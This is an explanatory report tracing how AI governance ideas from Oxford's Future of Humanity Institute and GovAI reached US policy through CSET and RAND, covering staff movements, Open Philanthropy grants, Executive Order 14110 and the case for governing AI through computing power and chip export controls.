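# How Oxford ideas on AI governance reached Washington through CSET and RAND

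## The Oxford researchers, the two think tanks and how to tell that an idea travelled

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence through laws, institutions and shared norms. Between 2019 and 2023, several ideas from this young field appeared in US executive branch policy, including monitoring or restricting the computing power that AI developers use. Researchers at the University of Oxford had developed many of these ideas earlier. Two American research organisations, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and RAND, employed many of the people and wrote many of the documents that came between the Oxford research and the policy. One can only settle case by case whether an idea reached Washington from Oxford and whether it was still the same idea by then.

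### The Oxford institutes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives an insider's history and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. In this account, FHI looked for large questions that universities neglected, showed that progress on them was possible, and then handed them on. It began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. AI became a main subject after 2009, when the chapter on AI in a book Bostrom was writing about threats to human survival outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far more capable than people.

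FHI's early AI work was mostly about how to control AI systems. It took up governance later, out of worry that a technical solution would be little use if developers did not adopt it. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, joined in 2017 to set up a Governance of AI Program and published its research agenda the next year. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, dates its founding to 2018 and lists two forerunners, the Oxford programme and a group at Yale that began in 2016. At the end of 2019 it had only seven core researchers and 16 affiliates, who wrote on subjects as varied as American public opinion, technical standards and export controls.

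GovAI left the university in 2021, and the two institutes explain the departure differently. Sandberg attributes it to the Philosophy Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. In its announcement at the time, GovAI said that Dafoe had the chance of a senior post at the AI company DeepMind, but Oxford would not allow a dual appointment, which GovAI needed to remain an Oxford centre. It also mentioned the lower administrative burden of an independent nonprofit, so both accounts may be true, but the job offer explains the timing.

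The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) remained under Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. GovAI continues under Ben Garfinkel, and computing power is one of its four main research topics.

"Oxford" is a loose label for where these ideas came from. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the case for governing AI through computing power. Of its 19 authors, five listed OpenAI as an affiliation, four listed GovAI, four worked at Cambridge and only two listed a part of Oxford University. An influential 2018 report on malicious uses of AI grew out of an FHI workshop, but its authors included Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Jack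 Clark of OpenAI and Helen Toner, who later helped found CSET. The Cambridge centre also had close ties to FHI, whose administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the centre's first executive director.

Oxford and the think tanks also overlapped. GovAI's report for 2019 lists Remco Zwetsloot as belonging to both GovAI and CSET, on papers that CSET published. The label "Oxford" makes sense only as shorthand for work that people at FHI or GovAI wrote or helped to lead, wherever their co-authors worked.

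### CSET and RAND

CSET opened in early 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Georgetown University described it as the largest centre in the United States for AI and policy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. He said that demand for AI policy analysis had grown much faster than supply.

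That remark reflects a difference between CSET and FHI. FHI, under Bostrom, tried to shield its researchers from outside pressure so that they could think about humanity's long-term future, while CSET set out to answer questions that officials were already asking. Its mission from the start was to study how new technologies affect national and international security, and it hired people who could read Chinese, handle large datasets and explain hardware. By 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Toner has led it as interim executive director since September 2025. CSET (2026) lists the American and Chinese technology industries first among its priorities, which also include the security and governance of the most advanced AI.

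RAND is much older and broader. It is a nonprofit research organisation that dates from 1948 and works on health care and education as well as defence. It runs four federally funded research and development centres, which are private bodies that do studies for the government over the long term. There is one each for the Department of Homeland Security, the Army, the Air Force and the office of the defence secretary (now titled Secretary of War). These contracts give RAND a standing in Washington that no university institute has.

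However, most of RAND's work on AI policy is done elsewhere in the organisation. Its Technology and Security Policy Center studied how technologies such as AI change competition and threats between countries. On 1 October 2025 it merged with a centre for biological risks to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). CAST's research includes how governments can use computing power as an instrument of AI policy. RAND describes much of CAST's research as independently initiated and supported by donors. RAND's researchers therefore often choose to write its AI papers themselves, with philanthropic money, and RAND's name on a paper does not prove that a government department asked for it.

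### The government offices

The White House offices that matter most here are the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign, defence and intelligence policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises on research and technology. By 2021, CSET reported that it had former staff in both.

The Commerce Department does more of the detailed work. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, the rules that require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. Commerce also houses the government's centre for AI safety, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre is formally independent, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

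Authority also moved in the same direction in October 2026, when President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a White House task force on AI (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described its first difficulty as reconciling Cabinet factions that disagree sharply. An idea that entered policy through Commerce in 2022 or 2023 may now depend on officials who had no part in adopting it.

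### Compute, training runs, operations and weights

Most of the ideas concern a few technical quantities. Current AI systems are mainly neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called the model weights. The weights do nothing useful at first. A computer feeds text or images through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

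Compute is the computing power used for AI and, by extension, the chips that supply it. Training uses more compute than any other stage of building a model. The amount depends mainly on how many weights the network has, how much data it is trained on and how many times that data is repeated.

Engineers measure a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that the chips perform. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the threshold for reporting to the government at 10^26 operations, roughly 17 times as many.

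A trained model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone who copies that file has the model without paying to make it, so proposals to restrict chips tend to come with proposals to guard weights.

### Intact, reframed or dropped

A policy idea has an instrument (the rule or tool), a target (who or what it covers) and a purpose (the harm it should prevent or the good it should do). An idea arrived intact if all three appear in the government text. It was reframed if the instrument remains but the target or purpose changes. It was dropped if the instrument is missing, even when the government endorses the underlying concern.

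In an invented example, an Oxford paper proposes that the owners of large data centres enter them in a register, so that safety inspectors know where somebody could build a dangerous AI system. If a ministry creates the register for the same owners and inspectors, it has taken the idea intact. If it registers only foreign-owned data centres, because it wants to catch spies, it has reframed the idea, since the register now covers a different group of owners for a different reason. If it gives a speech about safe data centres but creates no register, it has dropped the idea.

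Small changes need some judgement. If the paper suggested a cut-off of 100 megawatts and the ministry chose 80, the idea is still the same unless the lower cut-off brings in a different class of owner.

Purpose is harder to identify than the other two, since officials usually give several reasons for a rule and start with the one most likely to persuade. The word "security" isn't enough to identify it. GovAI now describes its central focus as the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security, and an official worried about a rival's army would use the same word. The reader has to check whether each text places the danger in the AI system, in a criminal who misuses it, or in a foreign state that gets it first.

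### Wording, dates and careers as evidence

The test compares two texts, but it cannot show that one caused the other, because officials can reach a sensible idea on their own. To show that, a researcher needs signs of contact, usually shared wording, dates in the right order and people who moved between institutions.

Shared wording is stronger evidence that an idea travelled when the wording is unusual. Two unrelated documents may both use the phrase "AI safety", but if both contain the same unusual number or peculiar definition, the match is hard to attribute to chance. Even then, both may have copied a third document. Sastry and colleagues credit a 2018 work by Tim Hwang as among the first to point out how much compute matters for governing AI. A hypothetical GovAI paper from 2021 and Commerce memo from 2022 could share phrases because both drew on Hwang, even if the memo's writer had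 never opened the GovAI paper. If the memo also contained a detail found in the GovAI paper but not in Hwang's work, GovAI would be the likelier source.

A citation is better evidence that an idea travelled than a resemblance is. CSET has pointed out that White House reports cite its research. Those citations show that somebody had the research to hand, but not whether they took a recommendation or a statistic from it.

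Publication dates are most useful for ruling out sources. The compute paper by Sastry and colleagues has much in common with Executive Order 14110, but it appeared on 14 February 2024, three and a half months after the order, so the published version cannot have been a source for it. But ideas circulate before they are published, and an official could have heard an argument at a meeting two years before it appeared in print. Bostrom's article on the "vulnerable world", about technologies that could wreck any civilisation that develops them, circulated as a working paper in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2019. GovAI's report for 2019 mentions internal documents by Garfinkel, many of which were shared with Open Philanthropy but not with the public.

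The Oxford researchers also drew on work from Washington. Sastry and colleagues, for example, cite a 2020 study of AI chips by Khan and Mann, which CSET published.

Careers show who had the opportunity to bring ideas from one institution to another. Matheny went from CSET to the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security, and became president of RAND in July 2022, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Jason Matheny*. He could have brought ideas with him at each move, but he had come to CSET from government, so some of those ideas may have originated there.

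Influence is harder to trace when a person changes both jobs and views. In 2019 Jade Leung, Allan Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argued that export controls, unless governments used them carefully, were a poor tool for technologies such as AI, and a niche one at best. A hypothetical GovAI researcher might have agreed with them, taken a post at Commerce, read about Chinese military purchasing and then helped to write strict controls on chips. The researcher's career would connect Oxford to the rule, even though the rule contradicted what the researcher had believed at Oxford. Only dated writing from before and after the move could show when the researcher's view changed. Oxford colleagues may have influenced a change that came before the move, but the new job would better explain one that came after it.

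## The people and money that linked Oxford, CSET, RAND and the White House

Jason Matheny is one of the few people who have worked at Oxford, CSET, the White House and RAND, and he has led two of them. His official *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), from a House hearing, lists Oxford University among his early employers, along with the World Bank and Princeton, but gives no department or dates. Before CSET, he ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), an intelligence research agency. In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary advisory body.

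Matheny held his Oxford job too early to have picked up GovAI's ideas there. By 2016 he was co-leading a White House plan for AI research, according to CSET's biography of him, and Dafoe did not arrive in Oxford to start the governance programme until 2017. But Matheny shared an outlook with many people at Oxford. Effective altruists, whose movement took shape largely there, use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them rank AI among the gravest dangers. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* recounts that in 2017 Matheny told a forum of effective altruists that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" for them and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. He recommended think tanks and government contractors as a way to influence policy from outside.

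After founding CSET, Jason Matheny served in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence research, lists his titles: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for the same subjects at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A month after leaving, he was running RAND. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile from his first summer there, included both the competitiveness of democracies and the prevention of technological disaster in a short list of priorities. A RAND paper is therefore likely to discuss both rival states and dangerous machines.

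Helen Toner is a clearer link between Oxford's governance work and CSET. She was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as a research affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), before becoming CSET's first director of strategy and plans. Open Philanthropy's page on the founding grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, describes this history. Remco Zwetsloot belonged to GovAI and CSET at the same time in 2019, and Carrick Flynn also went from Oxford's governance group to CSET. Lennart Heim, who is listed second on the compute paper by Sastry and colleagues, moved from GovAI to RAND.

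### From CSET into government, and from government to RAND

More people moved into the Biden administration from CSET, and they reached higher offices. Tarun Chhabra had worked at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council under President Obama. He was a senior fellow at CSET from 2019 to 2021, according to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*. He then returned to the council, where he became coordinator for technology and national security, a title Matheny had also held. By February 2026 Chhabra was head of national security policy at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026).

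Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who wrote about cyber operations, was one of CSET's founding fellows. He joined the White House in 2021, became director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and then served as special adviser for AI from June 2023 to January 2025. These posts and dates come from CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) and Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025). He now teaches at Johns Hopkins University.

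Saif Khan, a lawyer with two physics degrees, studied chip supply chains at CSET. IFP's *Saif Khan*, a biography from the think tank where Khan now works, lists later posts as a director at the National Security Council and as the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy. The date Khan joined the White House is less clear. me.sh, a profile site and not a strong source, lists Khan at CSET until April 2022 and at Commerce from August 2023. But in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan counts Khan in the small group that came to the White House in 2021. Both may be right if Khan worked for the White House while still employed by CSET. Khan later had a similar arrangement with the University of Maryland, where ARLIS described Khan as a visiting professor also serving at the National Security Council.

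Jeff Alstott moved from the White House to RAND. He managed programmes in the intelligence community, then held posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy before becoming founding director of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025). While at RAND, he also ran a technology forecasting programme at the National Science Foundation, a government agency. ChinaTalk's *RAND's Jeff Alstott on How Facts Can Shape Tech Policymaking* introduces him as "the fairy godfather of DC AI policy".

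None of the biographies of Chhabra, Buchanan or Khan mentions a post at the Future of Humanity Institute or GovAI. Buchanan's connections to Oxford are a book with Oxford University Press and time as a quarterback for the university. If Oxford's ideas about AI reached these three, they came through reading or through colleagues such as Toner and Zwetsloot, which their job histories would not show.

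### Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and RAND

Open Philanthropy, Toner's former employer, paid for most of this. Its founding grant to CSET was $55 million over five years. It added $8 million in January 2021 and recommended another $38.92 million that August. It also gave $3.33 million for a study of biological research that could be misused. The four grants total $105.25 million.

Published totals are often lower. CSET announced an increase of $42 million, which matches the August 2021 grant plus the biological one, and put its total funding above $100 million. The Washington Examiner gives $97 million, which equals the original $55 million plus the $42 million increase and omits the $8 million in between.

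One of CSET's stated goals in the founding grant was to prepare staff and students for important roles in policymaking, so the fellows who left for the White House were doing what the funder had hoped for. The funder also wrote that it worried CSET might draw attention to AI too soon and bring on premature, harmful regulation, and that security officials confused technological superiority with safety. It said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left in March 2021, and the largest of the later grants came five months afterwards.

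RAND's grants are harder to add up, because three published totals for 2023 count different gifts. The first appears in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon (2023). Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used the second in a 2024 letter to Matheny. The third comes from Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles tax filings. The filings list the payer as Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna pay many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

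| Gift to RAND in 2023 | Bordelon | Cruz's letter | Tax filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and emerging technology, April | $5.5m | $5.5m | $5.5m |
| Biosecurity, May | $10m | not counted | $10m |
| AI and emerging technology, October | not yet made | $10.5m | $10.5m |
| Smaller payment, purpose not given | not counted | not counted | $0.67m |
| Total | $15.5m | $16m | $26.67m |

The filings label every payment "general support", so only the amounts link the payments to the named gifts. One figure still does not match, because Open Philanthropy lists a biosecurity gift to RAND of $14 million, not $10 million. The $14 million may be a separate later gift or a revised total.

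RAND took in more than $350 million a year at the time, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, so even the highest total is less than 8 per cent of one year's revenue. RAND was therefore far less dependent on this funder than CSET was. But Matheny could spend the gifts at his own discretion, which was unusual. He used the April money to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund, and some of the October money for a new centre for the study of China. RAND's AI policy work must have depended on these gifts much more than RAND as a whole did. The funding continued after 2023, with $6 million for Alstott's centre and, in September 2025, $10 million over three years for testing AI systems, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.

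Shared funding makes it harder to tell whether one institution influenced another. Open Philanthropy chose to back people who already worried about advanced AI. If a CSET report agrees with a GovAI paper, one institution may have learned from the other, or Open Philanthropy may have chosen people with the same beliefs at both.

### How a university professor came to work in the White House

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets the federal government borrow people from universities and other nonprofits when it needs skills that are hard to hire. They take instructions from the government but usually stay on their home institution's payroll, and can return to their old jobs afterwards. The agency and the institution agree on which of them pays the cost.

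The Washington Examiner described one such case in April 2026, based on documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Buchanan, who was then directing CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

The reimbursement weakens the simplest version of the complaint because, based on this record, taxpayers paid for Buchanan's time in government, not Georgetown or Open Philanthropy. The newspaper's case depends on less direct ties. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Anthropic later supported export controls like those Buchanan had worked on.

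Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship, followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that his ties to CSET did not mean its donors dictated his opinions.

The same article says, confusingly, that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". The export policy it credits to Buchanan is the set of controls on China that began in October 2022. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding a different and much wider rule, the "AI diffusion" rule, which covered exports to most of the world. The Biden administration had issued that rule in its last week, in January 2025. The Washington Examiner must mean the 2025 rule. Its earlier article, *Effective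 Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, appeared after August 2025 and treats the controls on China as still in force.

Other borrowed staff have cost the government less. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of several people who worked in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, including one who became its chief of staff.

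### The Horizon fellowship

Outside money also pays for the Horizon fellowship, the subject of Bordelon's report of 13 October 2023. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and the 1970 act lets it pay their salaries. Zwetsloot co-founded the institute after working at CSET. Open Philanthropy provided nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022, and Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023.

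Bordelon found more than a dozen fellows in important posts. The three senators who led on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning to require licences for advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at RAND and CSET. The Washington Examiner reported that one later fellow went to the Bureau of Industry and Security and studied how far export controls could reduce risks from AI and biology combined.

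Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows could draft laws on subjects in which their funder had policy interests. Former congressman David Skaggs wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that a focus on human extinction would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and the loss of privacy.

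Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursued no particular policy goals, did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that the foundation had played no active part in screening, training or placing them. The written record on screening is mixed. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophes, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Some fellows have since published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Of the fellows Horizon placed in Congress, nine worked for Republicans and six for Democrats.

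Horizon mattered less to the movement of ideas from Oxford than the attention it received suggests. Its first fellows arrived after CSET staff had entered the White House, and most of the cases in Bordelon's report concern Congress. The fellowship could have helped ideas spread or survive, but it came too late to explain how the early ones reached the National Security Council.

### The charge that funders stood to gain

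The critics' financial argument concerns ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the AI gifts to RAND, was on Anthropic's board in October 2023. A month before Bordelon's report, Matheny joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who help oversee it. Raji argued that if the government required licences for advanced AI, only a few large companies could comply, and their lead would become permanent.

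Levine said Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic and that the 2017 money was a grant for safety work, not an investment. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said RAND had reviewed Matheny's position for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz promised to put any gains from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

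Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the leading companies and leave smaller ones free. That is true of a small company that stays small, but Raji's point is about a newcomer that wants to catch up and would then have to meet the same requirements with far less money. Anthropic, however, was not asking for licensing, the rule that would supposedly enrich it. Its co-founder Jack Clark had said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", while Matheny and others at RAND recommended it. Anthropic may still have gained from other policies, but on licensing RAND was not following Anthropic's stated position.

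The sums were also modest by Washington's standards. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But lobbyists have to register, while few readers of a RAND paper would have known who paid for it.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Bordelon reported one direct contact between RAND and legislators. On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff from both parties and that it was not a RAND report, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final.

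RAND received its first gift for AI that same month. The gift is unlikely to have led to the proposal, which had already gone to 40 people by the 19th and so was probably under way before the money came. But the email shows that an unpublished proposal from a RAND researcher reached congressional staff.

In December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND staff, some of them recently arrived from the Biden administration, had shaped parts of Executive Order 14110. He had also obtained a recording of a RAND meeting at which colleagues objected to the direction of the AI work. In October, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had said at a RAND meeting that RAND's analyses "informed new export controls" and a major executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. An AI researcher whom Politico did not name said that think tanks should only help officials carry out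 their own priorities, and that RAND had become an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend important provisions. Liberty Nation, an opinion site hostile to the order, repeats the remark.

Hiday had already told Politico in October that RAND's strict guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". Bordelon put less emphasis on dictated conclusions when he explained the problem to Schreckinger (2023) in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. He understood that Open Philanthropy often named a subject and attached few other conditions, and that the volume of money discouraged sceptics from publicly criticising the focus on extinction. RAND's guidelines do not address the choice of subject, because a researcher can reach every conclusion independently and still work on the question that a donor chose. The claim about sceptics is hard to check because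 the people it describes are by definition unwilling to speak on the record.

In a letter of 13 September 2024, Cruz went further. He wrote that RAND had an "outsized role" in the order, citing Politico's report that RAND staff supplied substantial drafts, and that the order captured all six recommendations a RAND official had given Congress. He demanded by 27 September a full account of RAND's part, including the names of everyone who had worked on the order or advised on it. He also accused RAND of helping the administration to censor social media, and called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. He was wrong about Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, though Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic.

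In 2025, a RAND spokesperson responded to the same accusation by telling Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order, but that RAND researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked. This is compatible with Matheny's remark to his staff, which was about RAND's analyses and not his own drafting. The spokesperson added that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI. That is surprising, because Bordelon described Alstott's September 2023 testimony to a Senate panel as being about existential risks.

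The two sides agree that RAND's researchers supplied material before Biden signed the order, and RAND's own statement is the best evidence of this. They disagree about whether RAND volunteered its recommendations or waited for requests, and about whether its role was proper.

### What the staff brought with them

No one in the White House has made a comparable admission that an idea came from Oxford. In his ChinaTalk account, Buchanan credits other work. He became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power would decide who led in AI, as researchers worked out the "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably when developers train them with more compute and data. He singles out a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, and then GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that May. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States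 should worry less about data and more about computing power.

Buchanan published that article before he took office, so he brought the idea from CSET to the White House. He recalls a colleague there telling him that he had worked out the theory, but that "what we're doing here is practice". Years later, he answered that he and others had written the theory down in 2019 and 2020.

His memory of where the theory came from may be less reliable. He was speaking five years later about a policy he is proud of, and people remember the argument that convinced them better than where they first heard it. CSET employed people from GovAI while he was forming his view, so he may have heard the theory from them. But the AI companies had published the scaling results, and a careful reader at Georgetown could have seen what they meant for policy without help from Oxford.

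Matheny and Alstott had worked in the White House before they went to RAND, so an idea that RAND sent to the administration in 2023 could have started in the administration in 2021.

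## Computing power as a means of governing AI

Buchanan's view that computing power would decide who led in AI is half of an argument for compute governance that researchers had been assembling since 2016. The other half is that governments can control computing power, or at least track it, far more easily than they can control ideas. Compute governance means using control over computing power, or knowledge of it, to influence who builds AI and how.

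### The argument, premise by premise

By the time Sastry and colleagues published their full version of the argument for governing AI through computing power in 2024, the United States had already restricted chip exports to China and told developers to report their largest training runs.

Their argument begins with the claim that the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. Chip performance for the same price took two years or more to double, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. They had good reason to, because in the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, each tenfold increase in compute cut a model's average error in predicting text by about 11 per cent. Small cuts in error have come with large gains in ability, but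 the scaling laws do not reliably predict when a model will acquire a particular skill.

The next premise is that governments can detect, withhold and count chips. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, enough for about 20,000 American homes, and it needs a large building with permits and a power supply. The owner of a chip can refuse access to it or unplug it. A published algorithm, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

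A regulator who counts chips can also estimate what their owner could train. If each of those 20,000 chips sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, the cluster performs 8 × 10^18 a second. It would need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. Nobody can add up the abilities of a team of researchers in the same way.

The last premise is that only a few firms make the chips and the machines used to produce them, so a government can go to these suppliers instead of having to find every user.

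Sastry and colleagues conclude from these premises that compute can give governments three abilities. The first is visibility, or knowing who is building what, which could come from developers' reports or an international register of chips. The second is allocation, or steering compute towards some projects and away from others, for example by subsidising university researchers or slowing the overall pace of AI development. The third is enforcement, which could go as far as building limits into the chips' network connections so that nobody could join enough of them together for a forbidden training run. The authors offered these measures as illustrations and disagreed among themselves about which would be wise.

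They also explained why governments should act before a model is used harmfully, rather than only punish harmful uses as they do with most products. A finished model runs on relatively few chips, so a thief or a foreign government can run a copy where no regulator will see it. Developers are easier to notice during training, which requires more chips.

### What the early texts added

The earliest Oxford text in this line of thought lacked the premise about suppliers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) asked what would happen if AI developers published all their algorithms. He reasoned that access to computing power, and possibly data, would then matter more in determining who had the most capable systems, and noted that governments could control computing power to some extent. But he also called it "fairly widely distributed", almost the reverse of what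 Sastry and colleagues would write about advanced chips. Bostrom was considering all the world's computing power, and he wanted to know whether existing governments and elites would keep their influence. He did not propose regulating chips. The journal *Global Policy* published the paper in 2017.

In February 2018, an appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that grew out of an FHI workshop, suggested regulating AI by monitoring its inputs, most obviously hardware, as inspectors already monitor nuclear material and chemical plants. It proposed a public or semi-public database of the world's computing resources, which might later support enforceable limits on how people used hardware. The proposal was tentative, and the report left open whether such monitoring was feasible, whether it should cover video game consoles, and whether it might encourage countries to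 race for the most computing power. The monitoring was meant to predict or prevent misuse by anyone and did not target a particular country.

The premise about suppliers came a month later, from outside Oxford. Tim Hwang (2018), a research affiliate of the MIT Media Lab, traced the chip industry firm by firm in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Nvidia had 72.8 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that most AI developers used, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had 59 per cent of the market for making chips to other firms' designs. Hwang concluded that hardware was "one tangible point of control", easier to monitor than software or data. He also warned that this control might not last, because researchers might learn to train models on fewer examples, and worry about access to chips would give them a reason to try.

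Dafoe's 2018 research agenda contributed less to the argument itself, but it gave the new Oxford programme a reason to study computing power by listing it, along with data and talent, as an input that researchers should measure to forecast progress.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and many colleagues at OpenAI, Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere, also proposed using compute to help outsiders check what AI companies claimed about their own systems. It recommended that a company measure the compute for one project in great detail and publish the lessons, that engineers develop secure hardware for AI, and that governments pay for computing power so that academics could test companies' claims. Four years later, Sastry and colleagues found that developers still had no fully standard way of measuring training compute.

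### CSET's map of the chokepoints

CSET worked out where in the supply chain a government could act. Matheny (2019) did so in a letter to the Commerce Department that January, as CSET was starting up. He advised against controlling AI software, which is easy to steal and hard to define, or AI chips, because a country that could not buy them would learn to make them. His example was Intel, which lost Chinese supercomputer business to export controls, after which China built the world's fastest computer with its own processors. He recommended controlling the equipment that chip factories use instead. One lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, cost about $120 million, and equipping a factory typically cost more than $10 billion.

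The letter cites a report by Jeffrey Ding of the Future of Humanity Institute, but only for China's plans to subsidise AI. This citation is evidence that Matheny read Oxford's work, but not that he got the idea of controlling hardware from it.

Carrick Flynn is a better link between Oxford and CSET. Bostrom had thanked Flynn for help with several parts of the openness paper, and Flynn then wrote CSET's expanded version of the letter. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, added that equipment should be controlled first, because controls on chips would work only once other countries could not build their own chip factories. The acknowledgements include Jade Leung of Oxford's governance group as well as Toner and Zwetsloot.

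CSET's *AI Chips* (April 2020, although some web pages give 2023), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, explained why a country couldn't make do with older chips, which neither of the other two texts did. An AI chip performs many identical calculations at once, uses less precise numbers so that each calculation needs fewer transistors, and keeps data close to where it is needed. If a chip is a thousand times as efficient as an ordinary processor, that gain equals about 26 years of the industry's normal progress. Older AI chips can do the same work, but they use so much electricity that the total cost is at least ten times higher.

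In *Why AI Chips Matter*, a short brief for policymakers, Khan (2020) wrote that recent manufacturing technology made chips at least 10 times more cost-effective, and that specialised design made them another 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective for training. Khan multiplied these figures to get a combined advantage of between 100 and 10,000 times. Only 8.5 per cent of the world's chip factory capacity could make such chips.

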